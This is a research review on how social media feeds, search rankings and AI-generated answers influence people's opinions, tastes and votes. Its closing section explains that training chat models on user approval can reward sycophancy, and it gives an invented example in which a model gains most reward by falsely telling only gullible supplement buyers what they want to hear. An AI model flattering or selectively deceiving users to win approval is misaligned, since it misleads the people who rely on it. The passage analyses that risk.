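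Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But they rated the political posts selected for engagement 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political posts. The political posts in the engagement feed also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD. The audit therefore only partly supports the complaint that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want. The complaint holds for politics, but across all subjects Twitter's ranking did at least as well as showing the newest posts, which is a low standard.

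One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each post on whether the user said they wanted it (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the ten highest-scoring posts out of about 20. The resulting feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and contained fewer hostile political posts.

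But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer posts from political opponents. Their feelings towards the other side were not significantly better than after reading the engagement feed. A platform that gave users what they asked for could therefore make their feeds more pleasant while showing them less of what their opponents think.

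Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by hostility: when a reader rated two posts equally, the less hostile one ranked higher. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. A real platform might do even better because it could choose from thousands of posts. About half of the 20 posts in the study came from the engagement ranking, and few may have been civil posts from opponents.

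The audit took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether people's wishes change as they use a feed. Milli and colleagues also treat the choice of accounts to follow as the user's own, although they acknowledge that an engagement feed influences that choice over the years.

### Time people would rather not spend

People give up nothing by answering a survey, so economists have looked for evidence that users will pay to change their own behaviour. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) discuss an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers together call social media.

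Some participants could use the app to set daily time limits that took effect the next day. They had no financial reason to set limits, but 89% used the feature, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who could easily control their use would have little reason to pay for a limit.

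In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, about a fifth of the earlier reduction. The researchers interpret this lasting effect as habit formation, meaning that using the apps today makes people use them more later.

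This is some of the best evidence in this area that use itself changes later behaviour, but it concerns people's appetite for the apps, not for any particular subject or opinion. The identification problem also applies here, because people who had been away may have wanted the apps less, or the apps may have had less recent behaviour to use in choosing appealing posts.

The researchers combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes that people cut with the time limits. The larger figure estimates how much use would fall if self-control problems disappeared, which an optional limit is unlikely to achieve, so it depends more on the model's assumptions. The effect also varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more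 than 100 minutes for 13%.

None of this shows how much of the unwanted time is due to the ranking, because the experiment did not vary what the feeds showed. People can also overuse an app because of notifications, friends or boredom. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Short-video feeds have grown a great deal since 2020, so the figure could be quite different now.

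### Learning to express outrage

Research on values also needs to distinguish between the values, such as loyalty, that a user sees expressed in her feed, those she expresses in her own posts, and those she holds as personal standards. A change in what she sees or posts does not necessarily mean a change in the values she holds.

The best-known evidence on expression concerns moral outrage, which people feel when they think someone has violated a moral standard. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. They analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, using software trained to recognise outrage. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger dragged off a plane.

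When users' outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and for the response to their other tweets. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience rewarded.

People whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. They might have been copying those around them, or angry people might have chosen to follow extreme accounts. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people in each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes.

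In the first experiment, participants who had seen mostly outraged tweets were nearly five times as likely to begin with an outraged tweet as with a neutral one. Those who had seen only neutral tweets were more likely to begin with a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often as the experiment went on. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group that had seen neutral tweets, and those participants learned to choose them. People therefore learned to post whatever earned more likes, whether or not it was outraged.

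This is good evidence that rewards change what people post, and a ranking algorithm influences those rewards by determining how many others see each post. It is weak evidence about values, because the participants were picking from ready-made tweets to please an audience, which someone could do well without believing what the tweets said. Brady and colleagues state that their conclusions concern the expression of outrage and not the emotion itself.

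There is also direct evidence that expressed and felt outrage differ. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted how outraged they felt, and asked others to judge the tweeters' outrage from the tweets. The readers consistently rated it higher than the tweeters did. A user who adopts the tone that seems normal in her feed may therefore be imitating a level of anger that few people around her feel.

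### Feeds ranked by human values

Researchers have recently tried to control which values a feed shows. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses a language model to score each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and power. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores:

post's score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

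where v is how strongly the post expresses a value and w is the weight the user gives it. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets 5 − 2 = 3. The model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual judge's were.

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people pairs of feeds made from posts on their own X timelines. One feed in each pair was in X's usual order, and the other put posts expressing a particular value first. People identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature but did no better than chance with one ranked by reluctance to upset others. In a second experiment, with 250 people, combining several values made the feeds harder to recognise.

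*Alexandria* (2025) offers users a larger library of values and re-ranks their feeds as they browse. When given pairs of feeds, three language models identified the value-ranked one 71% of the time on average. This checks whether the ranking works as intended, but AI judges cannot show how people would respond to it.

These experiments show that a platform could make a feed noticeably more caring or more competitive, but they were not designed to test whether reading such a feed for a long time would change a person in the same way. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured people's values with a 57-item questionnaire and used the answers to rank feeds in the first experiment. They also found that the weights people chose for themselves often matched their personal values, but they did not test whether a feed changes those values. Ziv Epstein's survey of X users did not test this either, because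 it compared people's values with their feeds at a single point in time.

None of the studies described here measured the same people's values before and after months of using different feeds. Spotify's researchers and the short-video researchers followed behaviour for two to three months, and Allcott and colleagues followed phone use for about as long. Brady and colleagues had some users' tweets going back years, but tweets record what people chose to say in public, and the main analysis compared one day with the next.

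A proper test of value change would assign people to different feeds at random, repeat a questionnaire like Schwartz's over a year or more, and then give everyone the same feed before a final round of questions. It would probably need many participants, because any effect of a feed could be small compared with the influence of family, work and friends.

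## Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

A feed or search ranking might be less worrying if people noticed how it influenced them, because they could then discount it or look elsewhere. But there are several things they could notice. Suppose Maria reads about two candidates for mayor, opens four pages that praise the same one, and decides to vote for him. She may know that an algorithm ranked the pages but not notice that they favor one candidate. She may also know that she has changed her mind but think it's because she learned something. Researchers have mostly studied bias awareness, which means noticing that a ranking is slanted.

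### Knowing that a feed is ranked

In a 2015 paper, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw. When a friend's posts never appeared, participants often assumed the friend had decided to exclude them. Epstein and colleagues cite the study as evidence that most Facebook users were unaware of the ranking, although 40 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

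People are probably more aware now that their feeds are ranked. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and Facebook invites people to describe what they want to see, which makes the selection more visible. But people who know that a feed is ranked may still know little about how it is ranked. Few X users could say that an angry reply counts for more than a like.

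Many search users have assumed that results are ranked fairly. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of people who used search engines called them a fair and unbiased source of information.

### How many people noticed a slanted ranking

Epstein's group measured awareness of bias at the end of each experiment, after participants had chosen a candidate for the second time. In the British election experiment, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything about the search results that "bothered" them, and those who said yes could explain in a text box. People counted as aware only if their comments contained a phrase from a prepared list, such as "biased", "slanted" or "one sided". The researchers avoided asking directly about bias because a leading question can prompt people to report something they hadn't noticed.

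The table covers people who saw a biased ranking and got no warning, whether or not the ranking included an opposing result near the top to mask the bias.

| Experiment | Masking | Counted as aware |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first experiment | None | 25% of 68 people |
| San Diego, second experiment | Positions 4 and 27 swapped | 15% of 68 |
| San Diego, third experiment | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 0% of 68 |
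| US sample, Australian election | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 8.6% of 1,400 |
| India | Not stated | 0.5% of 2,150 |
| British election | None | 8.1% of 800 |
| Artificial intelligence | None | 38.2% of 246 |
| Fracking | None | 50.3% of 286 |
| Sexual orientation | None | 28.6% of 252 |

It is unclear how much masking helps to hide a slant in search rankings. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson state that ranking bias can be masked so that people show no awareness of it. Their San Diego results seem to support this, since awareness fell to zero as the masking increased, but the zero comes from only 68 people. When they used the same mask on 1,400 people across the United States, 120 showed awareness, which is almost the same rate as in the British experiment, where there was no mask.

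Epstein and Li describe their rates for artificial intelligence and sexual orientation as typical of unmasked rankings, but the British rate was far lower. The subject may explain some of the difference. A series of pages attacking fracking is easy to recognise, but an American who knows little about British newspapers may not realise that several articles about David Cameron come from his supporters.

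The Indian participants knew the candidates well, yet only ten of them counted as aware of the slant, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result. Perhaps they saw the slant but were so used to partisan coverage that it didn't bother them.

### What the question misses

Epstein and colleagues call their measure a lower bound. People may notice a slant and write nothing, or describe it in words that aren't on the list. People who like the favoured candidate may see the slant and not mind it. The measure can also overcount, because one of the listed phrases is "most of the articles were negative", which someone could write about the tone of the pages without having thought about their order.

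The clearest sign that the measure undercounts awareness comes from an experiment in which a banner told people that their results favoured a named candidate. Only 21.5% of them counted as aware, but the ranking also had less influence on the rest. Their vote manipulation power (VMP) was 23.6%, compared with 36.8% among "unaware" people who had seen no banner. Many of the "unaware" people who were shown the banner had probably read it and taken it into account without mentioning it afterwards. An awareness rate of 8.1% or 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that everyone else was fooled.

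### Whether noticing the bias strengthens it

Epstein and Robertson claimed that awareness of the bias in a ranking seemed to increase its effect. In the American experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias (95% confidence interval 32.4% to 57.6%) and 36.3% among the other 1,280 (32.6% to 40.1%). They suggested that people trust search rankings so much that a visible slant makes the favoured candidate look better. Epstein and Li later repeated the finding but said the reason for it was unclear.

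The American evidence for this is weak. The intervals overlap, and if awareness made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The Indian evidence is even weaker. VMP was 33.3% among the ten people who showed awareness and 10.5% among the others, but the higher figure corresponds to an increase from three supporters to four.

The British experiment is the best evidence for the claim. VMP was 67.9% among people who showed awareness (50.6% to 85.2%) and 36.8% among the rest (31.9% to 41.8%), a statistically significant difference. The reported percentages imply that about 65 people were aware and that the number of them supporting the favoured candidate rose from 28 to 47, a gain equal to 29% of the group, compared with 18% among the unaware. The gap is smaller by this measure because a smaller share of the aware group happened to support the favoured candidate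 at the start.

Even so, participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. People who read the pages closely may be more likely both to notice it and to be persuaded. The question also came after the reading, so someone who had just abandoned Ed Miliband after reading several critical articles had a good reason to remark that most of the articles were negative. In both cases, noticing the bias would go along with changing one's vote without causing the change.

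The same results do suggest that noticing a slant is not enough to protect people from it. In both the American and British experiments, the favoured candidate gained a great deal of support among people who had complained of bias.

### Putting warnings on search results

To test whether awareness of a biased ranking can protect people, researchers have to make some participants, chosen at random, aware of the bias. Epstein and colleagues did this with 3,600 participants in 39 countries in their study of the British election. A third of participants saw ordinary search results. Another third saw a banner with a caution symbol and a message naming the candidate their ranking favoured. The rest saw the same banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. In each third, 800 people had a biased ranking and 400 had one that alternated between the candidates.

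The table shows what happened to the 800 people in each third who had a biased ranking.

| Warning | VMP (95% interval) | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Net gain as share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% (34.2% to 43.9%) | 182 | 29 | 19.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% (18.0% to 26.2%) | 120 | 32 | 11.0% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% (10.3% to 17.3%) | 102 | 50 | 6.5% |

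The banner removed about two-fifths of the effect, and the banner with labels removed nearly two-thirds. Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, these results are much better evidence about awareness than a comparison between people who noticed the bias and people who didn't. The warnings worked less well against rankings that favoured Miliband. His net gain fell from 95 votes to 37 with the banner and labels, while Cameron's fell from 58 to 15. The sample leaned liberal, which may have made participants more willing to accept favourable pages about Miliband.

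The banner and the labels seem to have worked in different ways. The banner alone didn't significantly change which results people clicked or how long they read them, so it probably made them discount what they read. With the labels, people could see that pages supporting the other candidate began at the 16th result, and they opened more of those pages and spent longer on them. This fits the view that much of the search effect comes from reading mostly one side, though the banner result suggests that trust in the ranking also matters.

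More people switched away from the favoured candidate when they saw labels. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the warnings also provoked some people into rejecting that candidate, but those who switched may simply have read more of the other side. Only 6% of people who saw labels on a biased ranking switched away from the favoured candidate, while about 10% of those who saw labels on an alternating ranking switched in each direction. The labels therefore made a biased page work more like a balanced one, with no sign that people overreacted.

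The paper also concludes that awareness of the bias reduces the effect when there is a warning and increases it when there isn't, but the evidence for a reduction is weak. With the banner alone, VMP was 16.7% among people who showed awareness (8.7% to 24.6%) and 23.6% among the others (18.9% to 28.3%), and this difference could be due to chance. With labels added, VMP was slightly higher among the aware, at 15.9% compared with 13.3%. The aware groups with and without a warning also contain different kinds of people. Without a warning, about 65 people noticed the bias unaided, whereas the 172 who counted as aware with the banner must have included many who would otherwise have missed it.

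A vaguer warning might achieve less. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ludolph and others on vaccination searches, in which a general notice about misleading information had little or no effect unless it came with clear factual information.

Participants saw the warnings during one search, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to ignore a banner that appeared every day. Every warning was also accurate. A mistaken or dishonest label might sway voters too, so it matters who decides what each page favours. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would detect bias automatically. They add that rating whole news outlets would be simpler but less precise than rating individual pages.

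### Alternating the results

Even with a banner and labels, the biased rankings kept about a third of their effect. The only treatment that eliminated it alternated pages supporting Cameron with pages supporting Miliband.

The pages still persuaded people. Of the 400 people who saw the alternating results without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. About 23% changed their vote, close to the 26% among people who saw a biased ranking. But the switches nearly cancelled out, so Miliband gained only 13 votes overall.

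Epstein and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to require something similar for searches about elections. Such a rule would be fairly simple with two candidates. Epstein and Li think an exception for political candidates might be reasonable, but they acknowledge that for most other searches the rule would defeat the purpose of a search engine, because people generally want the best results first. On a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, alternating the results would give half the page to the side with almost no evidence.

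Users might also dislike more varied results. Han, Shah and Saelid (2021), in *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, paired real Bing results pages with more varied versions and asked people which they preferred. People generally preferred the originals because the results were more consistent and more relevant to the search. Their preferences also depended on where in the list the varied results appeared. However, the study measured satisfaction, and a voter could learn more from a balanced page even if they found it less satisfying.

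### Labels for people with strong opinions

Epstein's group tested its warnings mostly on people who knew and cared little about British politics. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, studied 203 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. One group saw plain search results, a second saw each result labelled as for, against or neutral, and a third saw the labels with highlighting on the words that had led the software to choose them. About half of the participants saw four results opposing their view at the top of the page, and the rest saw four neutral ones there.

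People who saw labels opened a more varied set of pages. Wu and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, as in the Spotify trial. When the top results were neutral, the average score was 0.24 without labels and 0.55 with them. The highlighted words had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the reader is better informed, though. Much of the increase came from people opening fewer neutral pages. Someone who reads one partisan page from each side scores 0.69, while someone who reads three neutral pages scores zero, even if each page sets out both sides fairly.

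The labels had no detectable effect on opinions. In every condition, people's answers moved by an average of 1.09 to 1.30 points on a seven-point scale. As in the earlier study by Draws and colleagues, the researchers analysed only the size of these changes, so they could have missed a push in one direction. They also told all participants beforehand that the results might be biased. This warning may have made people more cautious even when they saw no labels, and it makes the experiment a poor test of whether people notice bias for themselves. One participant did complain that results against atheism had been promoted to the top.

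Labels on a real search engine would probably be less reliable, because Wu and colleagues showed participants only pages that the software had classified correctly. The software scored 0.72 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

### When a feed changes and nobody notices

A slanted feed is harder to recognise than a slanted page of search results. A search user can scroll down and find pages supporting the other candidate, but someone reading a feed can't see what the system has left out or pushed far down.

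In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, one group of X users saw 91% fewer hostile political posts than its control group for a week. Participants were then asked whether the study's browser extension had affected their experience on X. 74.2% said they had noticed no effect, and the answers hardly differed between people whose feeds had changed and those whose feeds had not.

| Experiment | No effect noticed, changed feed | No effect noticed, unchanged feed |
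|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Hostile posts added | 72.9% | 73.7% |

People who reported an effect seldom described the real one. Some thought that X seemed better organised or that the site had slowed down. About 4% said they had seen more political content, but they were spread evenly across the groups, probably because an election campaign was under way. Piccardi and colleagues also trained software to predict from people's comments whether their feeds had been altered, and its accuracy was about the same as chance.

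This is good evidence that participants didn't work out what the researchers had done, so they are less likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. It is weaker evidence that participants noticed no difference in their feeds, because the question was about the extension. Someone whose feed had become calmer might have thought it was a quiet week in the news.

In the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, participants who saw two versions of their feed side by side could usually pick out the one ranked by a particular value. Ordinary users see only one version, so they may not notice even a large change.

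### Noticing a change in oneself

Epstein's group asked participants about the search results, and Piccardi and colleagues asked about the extension. Neither group asked whether participants noticed a change in their own views. In the search experiments, many people who switched candidates probably knew they had, since they had answered the same question only minutes earlier. They may have seen no reason to object, because the search was meant to help them decide.

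People are less likely to notice a change that takes place over months, partly because they misremember what they used to think. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked school students about busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools to reduce racial segregation. The students changed their views after a discussion with a persuasive student secretly working with the researchers. When they tried to recall their original answers, they remembered them as closer to their new opinions than they had been.

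People can also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and Johansson later altered people's answers to questionnaires about moral and political issues, and many participants defended the opposite of what they had first said.

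None of these experiments involved a recommender system, and secretly swapping a photograph is very different from gradually changing someone's interests. Still, the experiments are a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether social media has changed them. Someone who remembers her old opinions as similar to her present ones could honestly answer no, even if social media had changed her.

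A feed experiment could measure this error by asking people to recall their earlier answers. Suppose a man rates his interest in politics at 3 out of 10 in January and 7 in June, but in June he remembers his January rating as 6. His interest has risen by four points, but he is aware of only one. If the researchers had randomly assigned people to different feeds, they could also estimate how much of the rise the feed caused.

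Piccardi and colleagues assigned feeds at random and recorded people's feelings before and after. For such a test, they would also have needed to ask what participants remembered feeling at the start. Much of the research on tastes uses viewing and listening records, which show what people chose but not whether they thought their tastes had changed.

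## Whether the effect carries over to AI-generated answers

Search engines increasingly write their own answers. Google now places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the ranked links for many searches. Chatbots that search the web often give an answer instead of a list of links.

Suppose someone asks whether zoos should exist. A slanted search ranking would put pages defending zoos first, but the reader could still find their critics further down. A slanted summary could draw on pages from both sides and still favour zoos through its wording and choice of facts, for example by mentioning breeding programmes and leaving out cramped enclosures. The order of the links below the summary would matter less, because fewer people would open them.

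### How many people see AI answers, and what they stop reading

Google's AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports that overviews appeared on about 42% of the searches that American participants made in January and February 2026. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports them on 18% of searches by a different group of users in spring 2025. The ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, found overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined. Chatbots have also become a common way to search. In a Pew survey from June 2026, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, about four in ten American adults said they used chatbots to look for information.

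People click on fewer search results when they get an overview. In the 2025 data, users clicked on a result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. That comparison is observational, and the questions that trigger overviews may need fewer clicks anyway. To address this, Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide overviews from a random group of users for two weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. In a later article, they put the fall at 39.8% and reported that links inside overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

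The top three results lost the most clicks. A slanted ranking gets much of its influence from those positions, so someone who could only reorder the links would now reach fewer readers. Agarwal and Sen did not measure opinions. They found that participants whose overviews disappeared were no less satisfied with their searches and generally didn't work out what had changed.

### One answer from a box or a voice assistant

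Google showed answer boxes, short extracts above the links that answer a query, before it introduced AI Overviews. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested answer boxes and voice assistants on American voters choosing between Australian candidates they knew almost nothing about. The researchers scripted every answer, so the experiments measured the effect of receiving a single answer rather than the effect of AI-generated text.

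In the first experiment, 421 people used a search engine whose ranking favoured one candidate, and about half also saw a box favouring the same candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the box opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't.

The second experiment placed a slanted box above results that alternated between the candidates. The wording was blunt, and one box said "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". VMP was 38.6%, not far below the figure for a slanted ranking, although alternating results had removed the effect in the earlier British experiment. But only 119 people saw a slanted box, and the reported percentages imply that the number supporting the favoured candidates rose from 44 to 61. Participants' ratings of the candidates didn't shift significantly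 towards the favoured one, which would be surprising if the box had persuaded them. Some may have just followed the recommendation, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

In the third experiment, 1,138 people chose questions from a list of ten and heard answers from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. According to one answer, Scott Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The opposite group heard the same answer with the names swapped. Votes changed little in the control groups, which heard answers that did not consistently favour either man. In two of the groups with slanted answers, the researchers masked the bias by making the second answer favour the other candidate.

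| Answers heard | Masking | People who heard slanted answers | VMP | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 142 | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| 4 | None | 153 | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| 4 | Second answer | 156 | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| 6 | None | 145 | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| 6 | Second answer | 154 | 50.0% | 7.1% |

A single spoken answer shifted support two-thirds as much as six answers did. With support about evenly divided at the start, a VMP of 43.8% means that about 22 people in 100 changed sides. Participants rated their familiarity with both men at just over 1 out of 10, so one answer was a large part of what they knew. The swapped answers also contradicted each other, so some participants heard false or misleading claims. Because a search ranking only rearranges existing pages, these figures don't show that a spoken answer is more persuasive than a ranking.

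Few people suspected bias after one answer, probably because they had nothing to compare it with, but 40.7% did after six answers that all favoured the same man. A single contrary answer reduced that to 7.1%. Someone who reads one AI Overview is in much the same position as the people who heard one answer.

Epstein and colleagues also conclude that noticing bias makes people resist a slanted answer, the opposite of what they claim about rankings. In the unmasked four-answer group, VMP was 21.7% among people who reported bias and 75.0% among the rest. The gap was much smaller in the unmasked six-answer group, at 63.3% and 67.4%. As in the ranking experiments, the researchers did not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

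### How AI Overviews differ from Google's ranked results

The scripted answers show what a slanted answer could do. Researchers have also audited Google's overviews to see what they contain. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of overviews with both ranked results and a chatbot. The study used 11,500 queries, sent to Google in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the queries drawn from a representative set of real searches, and more often for queries phrased as questions.

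The researchers compared the sources with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.18, and since each list had about nine sources, an overview and the ranked results below it typically shared about three. An audit of Google's ranking is therefore a poor guide to the sources behind its overviews. The low overlap doesn't mean that the overviews' sources are badly chosen, since Google's ranked results had even less in common with Bing's by a related measure.

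The more important difference for public opinion is that an overview can answer a disputed question outright. When Grossman and colleagues asked 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, 33.4% of the overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot model. The audit counted how answers began, so some of these overviews may have presented both sides later. A plain yes may also be reasonable for some questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights.

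Researchers disagree about whether AI answers cite more or less credible sources than ranked search results do. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the sources behind overviews had questionable credibility ratings, only slightly more than the 10.6% for ranked results. Only about half of the sources had ratings. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025, and found that AI answers cited fewer highly credible sources than ranked results did. The AI answers also cited more right-leaning and centrist sources and fewer left-leaning ones. Xu and colleagues tested 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the sites cited by overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. The studies used different queries at different times, and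 Google may have changed its system between them.

A summary can also be wrong when most of its sources are sound. Grossman and colleagues recorded an AI overview that named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the match began. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim, and a ranked page would have shown that post as one link among many.

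Overviews are also less stable than rankings. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice under the same conditions, the two sets of sources had a similarity of 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ranked results. Two voters who ask the same question may therefore read different answers, and a regulator who runs the query only once may not see the answer either voter got.

### Whether slanted summaries change opinions

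*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* isolates the effect of a summary's slant particularly well. Each of the 2,004 participants viewed a mock results page about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word summary written by a language model, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information already on the page, so any effect came from selection and emphasis.

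People who read a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the harm summaries significantly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle.

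Participants could not click on anything, whereas in ordinary use a doubtful reader could open a link. They also answered questions right after viewing the page, and the effect might fade within a day.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preprint from August 2026, reports a similar result for a political question, whether to adopt ranked-choice voting. Slanted information from an AI search tool had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller one. Attitudes changed less among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. The two experiments had conflicting results on trust in AI. In the first, summaries generally had more influence on people who trusted AI, while in the second, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information.

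Neither experiment compared a slanted AI answer with an equally slanted ranking. The closest comparisons are between chatbots and ordinary web search. *ConSearcher* (2026) describes one in which people wrote essays on controversial topics, such as funding for sanctuary cities. Conversational search polarised people's opinions more than web search did and led them to seek out more material that agreed with them. A model whose answers favoured the user's opinion could make this worse.

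In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 British people to research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, while the effect of doing the research at all was 0.26. The data therefore rule out a large difference but not a moderate one. The result shows that an ordinary chatbot can inform people about as well as a search engine. The chatbots were not slanted, so it does not show that a biased one would be harmless.

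In a second study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told the chatbot either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs more than an ordinary chatbot did. But the reported analysis compares average changes in belief in true and false statements, so the persuasive chatbot's effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

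Evidence on AI persuasion outside search is also mixed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations shifted opinions even when the AI was not instructed to persuade, while *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that ordinary chats barely shifted them.

### Which findings about rankings still apply

Slanted information shifts the views of people who know little about a subject, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI-generated answers. Studies found this effect with search rankings, scripted answers and generated summaries, and prior knowledge often reduced it. An effect from exposure to one-sided material would also carry over, since people can read such material in a summary without opening a page.

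What people ask should also influence their beliefs when AI generates the answers. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's narrow queries helped reinforce their existing beliefs on Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing. Changing the algorithm to return broader information worked better than trying to change users' habits.

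The size of the ranking effect can't be carried over to AI-generated answers, because VMP measures votes, while the experiments on generated summaries measured attitudes to food and policy. No published experiment seems to compare the voting intentions of people shown a slanted generated summary with those of people shown a slanted ranking of the same pages.

Alternating the links, the best remedy for a slanted ranking, removed the effect when people had only links to read. But slanted boxes and summaries still changed people's answers when they appeared above or among balanced results. A rule requiring balance would have to apply to the text of the answer, which is harder to check than the order of a list.

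### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly train chat models to produce more of the answers people rate highly, much as engagement-driven feeds show more of what people click on. Like clicks, ratings stand in for something harder to measure, in this case whether the answer helped. People may rate an answer highly because it is correct or because it agrees with them. A model that learns to get high ratings by agreeing with people becomes sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or tells them what they want to hear.

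Training a model on user approval can reward it for misleading only the users who are susceptible. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask whether a supplement cures tiredness, and it doesn't. The 950 who are just curious approve of an accurate answer 80% of the time and a false "yes" 40% of the time. The other 50 have already bought the supplement, and they approve of the accurate answer 30% of the time and the false "yes" 90% of the time.

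| What the model does | Expected approvals |
|---|---|
| Tells everyone the truth | 760 + 15 = 775 |
| Tells everyone yes | 380 + 45 = 425 |
| Tells only the buyers yes | 760 + 45 = 805 |

The third policy earns the most reward, provided the model can recognise the buyers from what they write. As with feeds, nobody has to intend this. The model doesn't need to plan ahead either, because the reward comes from a single answer.

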